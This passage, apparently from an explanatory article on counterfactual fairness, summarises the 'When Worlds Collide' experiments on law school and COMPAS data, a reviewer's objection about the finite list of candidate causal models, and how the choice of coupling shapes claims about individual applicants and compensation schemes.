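"When Worlds Collide" tested its method on the law school data, combining the latent-knowledge model with the residual model, and on COMPAS, combining two graphs that differed in whether past offences affected the COMPAS score. In both datasets, predictions became more accurate as the limit on how much they could differ between counterfactuals was loosened. On COMPAS, even classifiers trained under fairly strict limits were much more accurate than one that made the same prediction for everyone. A lender using this method needs the counterfactuals only for training, so it does not have to infer each new applicant's background variables.

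A reviewer for NIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and does not say where the list comes from. The limit is real because a rule that is nearly fair under two models may be very unfair under a third, and checking a rule against two models with the same coupling is a weak test.

### The use of models that nobody can confirm

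An analyst who reports only G_s+ and G_s− and makes no claim about individuals does not need structural equations. These two quantities are enough to compare groups or to train a policy on qualification gain parity, but not to determine whether a rejected applicant would have got the loan with a different attribute.

An official who compensates the lowest-scoring members of s− because they lost most has already chosen a coupling, even without writing down a model. The lowest scorers lost most under the independent coupling, but not if ranks are preserved. An explicit model of the kind De Lara proposes makes that choice visible, so someone who objects to the compensation scheme can challenge the coupling and the lender can recalculate the payments.
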